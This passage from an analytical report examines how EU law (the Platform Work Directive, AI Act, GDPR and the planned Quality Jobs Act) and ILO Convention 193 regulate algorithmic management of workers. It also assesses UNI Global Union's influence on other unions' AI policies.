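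Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. That day the Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) had also called on states to pass the necessary laws. The Netherlands probably missed the deadline. *Draft legislative proposal for the Platform Work Act open for consultation* (Boot, 2026) reported that the Dutch bill was still at public consultation in August, which left parliament little time to pass it. The bill would presume employment where at least two indicators of direction and supervision are present, much as the Commission had proposed for the whole EU in 2021.

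Delay directly harms workers because they generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it.

### The AI Act and the GDPR

Ordinary employees have to rely on two broader laws. The GDPR covers personal data in every workplace. The EU AI Act treats many systems for hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring as high-risk, and imposes duties on the companies that supply them and the employers that use them.

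| | Platform Work Directive | GDPR | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is protected | People working through digital platforms | Anyone whose personal data an employer uses | Workers and applicants subject to high-risk AI |
| Information | Main factors in automated decisions and their importance | Data held, and the logic of fully automated decisions | Notice to workers and representatives before use |
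| Human involvement | A human takes the most serious decisions | Human intervention on request if a serious decision was fully automated | Trained staff oversee the system |
| Consultation | Required with employees' representatives | Workers' views on risk assessments "where appropriate" | No new duty |
| Start | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | May 2018 | Employment rules from 2 December 2027 |

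The AI Act's rules on employment were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them by 16 months through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify its technology laws. The same package removed AI safety components in machinery from the Act's high-risk rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026) objected in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the machinery law. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons. In Europe, this would probably rule out the tone-of-voice scoring that Santander's call-centre workers fought in Texas.

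Even when the AI Act applies in full, it will require fairly little of employers. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Pape (2026) notes that employers will probably have fewer obligations than the suppliers of AI systems. They must inform workers and ensure human oversight, but they do not have to negotiate. The Act also covers only software that meets its definition of AI. A simple rule that flags any warehouse worker who goes ten minutes without scanning an item may fall outside the Act, although it has the same effect on the worker as an AI system that does this.

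The labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a system can comply with data protection law such as the GDPR and still impose unreasonable targets. A call centre might collect nothing except the length of each call, explain exactly how it uses the figure, and require twelve calls an hour. Agents would then have an average of five minutes per call, even when a customer is distressed. Their main grievance would be the target, and privacy law does little to regulate targets as such.

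Workers could also lose some of their GDPR rights. The Commission has proposed letting companies refuse requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection. This could easily cover requests by workers, who usually want the data to contest a dismissal or a pay cut. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found that the proposal weakened the data protection rights of all EU workers. Uber drivers have used data requests to defend their rights, and UNI helped Amazon workers make them in 2022.

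### The call for a directive on all workplaces

The ETUC, to which UNI Europa belongs, led the push for a law covering every workplace. While the Platform Work Directive was still being negotiated, ETUC (2022) drafted a resolution asking its executive committee to call for a directive on algorithmic systems at work. On 13 October 2025, ETUC (2025) wrote to members of the European Parliament asking for a dedicated directive requiring human oversight of all AI-driven decisions and giving unions a key role in introducing and managing the systems. It also wanted protection against job losses and deskilling, which the Platform Work Directive barely addresses.

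A list of demands from the following month was more specific. It would require employers to disclose their use of AI, its logic and its effects, and to involve unions in decisions to deploy it. Under the heading "Human in command", ETUC demanded that workers have the right to "challenge and overturn AI decisions". Taken literally, this would let a worker cancel an unwelcome decision without anyone else's agreement. The kind of appeal Briône recommended would be easier to defend.

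On 17 December 2025, the Parliament adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose a directive. The Parliament wanted the directive to require employers to tell workers about the systems they use and consult them before introducing systems that affect pay, working time or evaluation. A human would have to make decisions on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay and discipline, and workers could ask for an explanation. Employers would be barred from processing data on workers' emotional or neurological state, monitoring private communications or tracking workers' location outside working hours. The Parliament also called for safeguards for mental health and work-life balance. Much of this would extend the platform rules to shops, banks and call centres, which those rules do not cover.

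The Parliament can request a law but cannot formally propose one. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Committee Recommends Commission to Propose EU Directive on Algorithmic Management* explains that such a request needs a majority of all 720 members. The Commission then has three months to answer and, if it agrees, should present a proposal within twelve months or include one in its next work programme.

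### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission answered the Parliament by letter on 10 March 2026, according to the Commission's *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026). By then it was already preparing a Quality Jobs Act. In September 2024, more than a year before the resolution, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had asked Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible for employment, for an initiative on algorithmic management.

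EU rules require the European Commission to consult unions and employers twice before it proposes social legislation. In the first round, from December 2025 to January 2026, it heard from 12 trade unions and 22 employer organisations. The second round ran from 20 July to 28 September. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five subjects, alongside health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. The Commission wanted automated decisions to be more transparent and employees to be protected from excessive monitoring.

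It did not promise to do this through binding law. The ETUC complained in July that the plans lacked ambition and that the Commission's non-legislative options would not bring the change workers needed. At the end of August, DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* noted that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several separate measures. A single directive would tie algorithmic management to more contentious subjects, while separate measures would let governments drop it without losing the rest.

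Unions also differ in their priorities for the Act. On 1 December 2026, 800 workers rallied in Brussels over subcontracting, labour intermediaries and inspections with three other European union federations, for construction, food and tourism, and transport. EFBWW, the construction federation, said the three would judge the Act on whether it included binding rules on subcontracting and intermediaries. An Act with weak rules on algorithms could therefore still satisfy them.

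Mînzatu had hoped to present the proposal in early December. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), a Slovak news report of 7 December, gave the expected date as 15 December and said unions were asking the Commission to rework the Act. 15 December is two days before the first anniversary of the Parliament's resolution.

The Platform Work Directive took almost three years to pass after it was proposed, and governments then had two more years to apply it. If a proposal on algorithmic management followed the same timetable, a bank clerk would gain enforceable rights around the end of 2031. Management software will have changed a great deal by then, so rules about decisions and their effects are likely to stay relevant longer than rules about particular technologies.

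### The employers' case

Agence Europe's *Quality jobs* reports that the ETUC and BusinessEurope, the main European employers' organisation, disagreed in the first consultation about whether new legislation was needed. In Pape's summary, BusinessEurope considers job quality in Europe generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. This position concerns job quality in general, but there is a good case against a new law on algorithms in particular.

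Employers must already comply with the GDPR, health and safety law, duties to inform and consult workers, and soon the AI Act. Courts are also interpreting the existing rules more broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. An employer whose managers merely approve a program's scores may therefore already be breaking the GDPR. The French authority's fine against Amazon showed that data law can sometimes apply to the pace of work too. On this view, governments should enforce existing laws and see how the AI Act works before they add new ones.

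The argument is persuasive for fully automated dismissals and excessive surveillance, where existing law is strong but poorly enforced. It is less persuasive for targets, scheduling and consultation. The GDPR gives unions no right to negotiate over the number of calls workers take an hour, so better enforcement would not provide one. Health and safety law is more relevant, but it usually requires someone to show that the pace of work is a risk.

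Cost is a more serious objection for small firms. If an assessment takes 40 hours regardless of company size, that is two hours per worker for a shop with 20 employees and less than three minutes per worker for a chain with 1,000. The small shop probably bought its scheduling program ready-made and cannot explain how it works. But excluding small firms would leave out many workers. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 survey in which 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU said they used AI or algorithmic management. A better solution would be to make vendors supply a standard assessment for all their customers, and to require more only when an employer uses the software for discipline, pay or close monitoring. The platform law already adjusts one cost to company size by setting a threshold for paying experts.

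The Parliament's own research estimated that 42 per cent of EU workers are subject to algorithmic management. This figure is unrelated to the 42 per cent of companies in the October survey and the 42 per cent of unions that UNI Europa described as bargaining on AI. It also depends on how algorithmic management is defined. If the definition covers any use of software to manage people, a worker who receives a rota from a program counts the same as one whose scanner times every item. The estimate is a reason to take the subject seriously, but it does not settle the argument about cost, because it measures how many workers a directive might reach, not how many are harmed or what their employers would have to spend.

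Aloisi and De Stefano cite research by the EU agency Eurofound that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with exhaustion and job strain, although workplaces that are already stressful may also monitor more. They also describe an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains from the technology. The sample is small and favourable, since Germany has strong works councils, but the result counts against the assumption that consultation must make companies less productive.

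### UNI Europa's own part

The ETUC sent the letter to the Parliament and drew up the detailed demands for a directive. UNI Europa's contributions included the 2019 paper, Roethig's public support for the platform proposal, and the 2024 studies of bargaining and management software. UNI Europa also negotiated directly with European employers' associations. Its finance section signed a joint declaration on AI with insurance employers in 2021 and another with banking employers in 2024.

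These joint texts support training and human control of AI, and they give unions something to cite when a bank or insurer refuses to discuss the subject. They do not bind individual companies, so a national union still has to turn them into a collective agreement, which some unions are too weak to negotiate.

Any of this work is difficult to connect to particular words in EU law. Roethig's office said that the 2021 proposal included "key trade union demands", a claim about the union movement that does not credit UNI Europa with any clause. The rule that a human must make any decision to close a worker's account entered the text later, during negotiations between the Parliament and national governments. Similar vocabulary is weak evidence of UNI's influence, because "human in command" was in the EESC's opinion before UNI adopted it, and the ETUC and the main employers' organisations had agreed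 on a "human in control" principle in a 2020 framework agreement on digitalisation.

The ETUC's draft resolution and UNI Europa's studies both came before von der Leyen asked Mînzatu for an initiative in September 2024, so they may have had some influence. But the Commission had just spent almost three years negotiating rules on algorithms for platforms, and extending them to other workplaces was an obvious next step. Earlier drafts would be stronger evidence if they showed that legislators adopted a provision that only UNI Europa had proposed.

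## Influence on other unions and international standards

### UNI's demands since 2023

UNI seems never to have revised its ten principles, which its 2018 congress in Liverpool adopted. *Rising together for decent work in the digital age*, UNI's report for its 2023 World Congress, still called them the "foundation" of its work on technology. Most of the report's demands, such as notice of new systems and human decisions on discipline, repeat those in the 2023 bargaining guide. UNI also suggested a shorter working week as an alternative to job cuts.

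These demands keep the parts of the 2017 list that an employer can agree to. The report does not mention robots' legal status, autonomous weapons, the "8798" check or UNI's proposed convention on ethical AI, and it notes only that others want a global regulator. In 2017 UNI wanted every AI system to have a "black box" as a recorder, but in 2023 it used the term in the opposite sense, insisting that algorithms "must not be black boxes".

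In 2023, UNI argued that algorithmic management mostly makes people work faster, while a generative AI chatbot could reduce the time a task needs and therefore the number of people doing it. At the time, it thought chatbots were too unreliable for most purposes and knew of very few companies that had cut jobs because of them. But in UNI Global Union's *At WEF in Davos, UNI General Secretary calls for urgent action* (2025), Christy Hoffman said that in just two years many employers had gone from talking about boosting workers to talking about replacing them.

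Hoffman took the same concern to the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025. She told governments to choose between growing inequality from AI and a real say for workers in how it develops (UNI Global Union, *UNI GS to AI Action Summit*, 2025). She expected AI to displace many millions of people within five years, even on modest projections, though she named none. In a 2025 interview with Eco-Business, *Q&A*, she called for notice, a say in how employers use the technology, meaningful retraining and a shorter week. She also wanted companies that develop or deploy AI to pay taxes in proportion to its impact. By January 2026, she was warning that private companies would capture the gains from AI and leave society with the costs (Dludla, *UNI Global Union warns of AI-driven job losses, rising techno-authoritarianism*, 2026).

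The older demands are of limited use against job losses. A worker rated poorly by a program can ask for an explanation and appeal to a manager. But if a bank closes a whole department because software can do the work, there may be no automated decision to appeal, since a human will have approved the redundancies. Notice and retraining still help, but the tax proposal requires legislation.

UNI now also speaks for people left out of the 2017 principles, including the content moderators and data labellers who make AI systems usable, often for low pay in poorer countries. It backs the African Tech Workers Rising project. UNI Europa reported that Sonia Kgomo, a former Facebook content moderator, represented the project at the Paris summit.

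### The OECD principles

UNI's positions are easier to establish than its influence on other unions and international standards. The strongest evidence of influence would be that UNI helped draft a text. A citation is weaker evidence because it shows only that the drafters knew UNI's work. Similarity between the texts is weaker still, because both may have drawn on the same source.

UNI's strongest claim to influence concerns the OECD's AI principles of May 2019, which it worked on with the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), the body that represents unions at the OECD. Colclough, who probably drafted UNI's own principles, said she was proud "to have been part of this work", and by 2023 UNI said it had played a "key role". All OECD members signed the principles, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Costa Rica, and the G20 later adopted them.

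Under the OECD's clauses on work, which UNI Global Union reproduced in its announcement, governments should ensure a "fair transition" for workers, partly through social dialogue (talks between unions, employers and governments). They should also aim for the benefits of AI to be "broadly and fairly shared". Both ideas are in UNI's 2017 principles, but UNI had adapted the second from the Asilomar list, so the OECD could have taken it from elsewhere. UNI is more likely to have influenced the wording on social dialogue, because unions had at least as much reason as anyone to want it. However, TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, could have secured that wording without UNI's help.

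Hoffman welcomed the OECD principles as a "much needed regulatory framework", though they are only recommendations to governments and a worker cannot use them against an employer. UNI and TUAC wanted more at the time, including stronger bargaining rights and union seats on the OECD's new AI observatory.

The OECD's catalogue of AI tools lists no use cases for UNI's 2017 principles. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used them, because the catalogue depends on users to submit examples, and a union that has negotiated a clause on scheduling software has little reason to tell the OECD. But UNI could have submitted an example itself, and apparently it has not.

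### ILO Convention 193

On 12 June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted its first convention on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers self-employed platform workers as well as employees. Platforms must tell workers, before they start, which automated systems monitor or evaluate them or generate decisions about their work, and how far these systems affect their conditions. Platforms must also give this information to workers' representatives. A worker can ask for a written explanation of any significant automated decision that harms their working arrangements and access to work. If the system withholds money, suspends an account or ends the engagement, the worker can ask for a review "as appropriate", and governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement".

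The Convention's rules are weaker than those of the EU's Platform Work Directive, which requires a human to decide on suspensions. Under the Convention, software can suspend a courier immediately, and the courier has a right to a review afterwards. Platforms must inform workers' representatives about automated systems but do not have to consult them before introducing one. The Convention does require consultation with unions about how a country implements it.

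The labour lawyer Valerio De Stefano followed the negotiations for the Workers' Group at the request of the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC). In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026), he argues that "review" has to mean review by a person who can reverse the decision. This reading is sensible, since having the same program check the same data again would achieve little. However, a government that wants to do less can still cite the word "appropriate", which appears in both halves of the rule. De Stefano had also drafted a convention for the ITUC with detailed provisions on consultation, bargaining and impact assessment. The articles on automated systems in the final text contain none of these, although he thinks that promoting "responsible use" should include promoting bargaining.

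UNI supported the ILO's efforts on platform work, but it is unclear whether it shaped them. In UNI Global Union's *UNI GS at ILC* (2025), Hoffman congratulated the ILO's 2025 conference on those efforts and asked it to reinforce workers' right to negotiate over technology. UNI has no vote at the conference, where each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and international union bodies attend as observers (IndustriALL, 2025). However, UNI's affiliates may have had people in the national delegations.

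The official record is unlikely to show much more because, according to De Stefano, the spokespersons for employers and workers negotiated the articles on responsible use, explanation and review behind closed doors. In *ILC114* (2026), a closing statement to the conference, the European Union regretted that the procedure had not reflected proper three-sided negotiation. *Historic victory for platform workers*, from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), credits more than eight years of campaigning by the ITF, its affiliates and "the wider labour movement". UNI belongs to that movement, but this does not connect it to any particular clause.

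The Convention requires governments to ensure that platforms use automated systems responsibly, in line with fundamental rights that include freedom of association and collective bargaining. De Stefano calls this "decent work by design", because platforms would have to consider these rights while building a system. UNI's "8798" proposal of 2017 also sought to build those two rights into software, but the Convention does not include the proposal's automatic shutdown. De Stefano compares the provision with "privacy by design" in data protection law, which is a more likely model than a proposal UNI had stopped promoting.

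The Convention takes effect twelve months after two countries ratify it, so it cannot be in force before June 2027. It binds only countries that ratify it and, like the EU directive, covers only platform work.

### Other unions' policies

The clearest citation is in a 2025 manual by the ETUC, which links to UNI's companion list on workers' data and summarises all ten points. Its references also include UNI's 2020 guide and UNI Europa's database of agreements. The manual recommends that unions train organisers and build in-house teams to recover and analyse members' data, and a reader who follows this advice could well use UNI's list. The manual also presents proposals from the Spanish confederation CCOO and from two data rights groups, Worker Info Exchange and Privacy International. Because UNI Europa belongs to the ETUC, the citation is weaker evidence of UNI's reach than one from an outside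 organisation would be.

The ETUC thinks UNI's list goes well beyond EU legislation in calling for data minimisation and a company body to govern data. It is right about the company body, but the GDPR already included data minimisation, the rule that an employer should collect no more data than it needs. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, the year before UNI published its list.

In October 2025, IndustriALL, the global union federation for manufacturing, mining and energy, and the AFL-CIO, the main confederation of American unions, each published an AI policy titled *Artificial Intelligence*. Neither policy cites UNI, but both cite almost no one else and have no reference list, so the missing citation proves little about UNI's influence. The policies' wording is a better guide.

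| | UNI Global Union, 2023 | IndustriALL, 2025 | AFL-CIO, 2025 | ILO, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | Clear explanations without technical jargon | Details of the algorithms, the data and how decisions come about | Easy-to-understand explanations; right to know what data employers collect | Notice of automated systems; written explanation on request |
| Human review | A human decides on discipline and pace of work | No specific right | Human review of automated decisions, with a right of appeal | Review of the most serious decisions, with "appropriate human involvement" |
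| Consultation | Notice before introduction; employers inform, consult and train union representatives | Joint committees with AI developers; regular joint audits | Negotiation over adoption; a role in research and development | Information for representatives, but no duty to consult them |

The similarities are general, and the differences suggest that IndustriALL did not copy UNI directly. IndustriALL complains about a lack of human control, but its demands in *Artificial Intelligence* do not include a right to have a person review a decision, which is the most familiar item in UNI's guides. An organisation working from UNI's text would probably not have left this out deliberately. IndustriALL also proposes more than UNI does on money, including profit-sharing, equity schemes and progressive taxes on the gains from automation.

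The AFL-CIO, the American confederation, is closer to UNI on that point. In *Artificial Intelligence*, it demands human review and a right to appeal automated decisions about scheduling, discipline, pay, hiring and firing. It also demands a right for workers to override an AI system on professional grounds, which matters more to nurses and pilots than to cashiers. The two organisations disagree on data. The AFL-CIO wants "clear consent and opt-in requirements", whereas UNI, in its data principles, rejects consent as a basis for processing data at work. This difference suggests that the AFL-CIO did not draft from UNI's list. Its position makes more sense in the United States, which has no general federal privacy law, so a consent rule would at least be an improvement.

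The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Transport unions adopt global principles* also announced demands on AI, from unions representing more than 16.6 million workers. UNI is therefore now one of several global federations with an AI policy.

### Ideas from the affiliates

Some of the traffic runs from national unions to UNI. On 11 November 2024 more than 100 union leaders met at its headquarters in Nyon to learn from unions that had already won protections. UNI Global Union's *Unions gather to share, learn and strategize on AI's "perils and promises"* (2024) describes four case studies:

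- The western branch of the Writers Guild of America presented the contract it won after a 148-day strike. By UNI's account, the contract prevents AI from replacing writers' work and requires fair pay on projects that use it.
- IATSE, which represents film crews and stage workers, described regular consultations with employers and a new training programme.
- A speaker from the German union ver.di explained how Deutsche Telekom's works council had secured a ban on using AI to analyse employees' mental or emotional states.
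- The Communications Workers of America (CWA) presented principles for bargaining over AI that it had drawn up itself.

CWA also reported that its members at the Associated Press won a contract rule allowing the news agency to use generative AI only with employees' direct involvement and oversight. The contract also bars the agency from using AI to dismiss anyone, eliminate a position or cut benefits. That ban goes further on job losses than anything in UNI's bargaining guides.

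In its 2023 congress report, written while American writers and actors were on strike, UNI predicted that their dispute would set a precedent for other unions. UNI's 2017 principles did not address performers' control of their voice and image. It took up the issue because its members in the film industry were already fighting over it.

CWA may also be a more direct source than UNI for the AFL-CIO's policy, since it belongs to the confederation and had published its own AI principles by 2024. This is a guess, because the AFL-CIO does not identify its sources.

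### Older sources of the same demands

Unions could also have reached similar positions independently. Hoffman suggested this in Paris when she said that unions had negotiated over new technology "for a very long time". In its 2023 report, UNI Global Union traced decades of such bargaining, mostly in manufacturing, and argued that the principles developed there applied equally to algorithms. The AFL-CIO put the history at over a hundred years. A union that has bargained over assembly lines and computers will ask for notice, training and a share of the gains when any new technology is introduced.

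Data protection law explains the demand for human review better than that history does. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and it listed "performance at work" as an example of what such processing might evaluate. Under the ILO's 1997 code of practice on workers' personal data, employers should not base decisions about a worker solely on automated processing, and should inform and consult worker representatives before introducing electronic monitoring. In its 2017 data principles, UNI called on employers to respect the ILO code.

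The core of UNI's programme was available to any union twenty years before UNI published it, and the ILO's voluntary code of 1997 was stronger on consultation than its binding Convention of 2026. Common sources are therefore a better explanation than direct borrowing for most of the resemblances between UNI's programme and other organisations' texts. Borrowing would be more plausible if another organisation had repeated something peculiar to UNI, such as the "8798" algorithm or the extension of the ethical black box to office software, but neither appears in the OECD's clauses on work, the Convention, or the policies of IndustriALL and the AFL-CIO.
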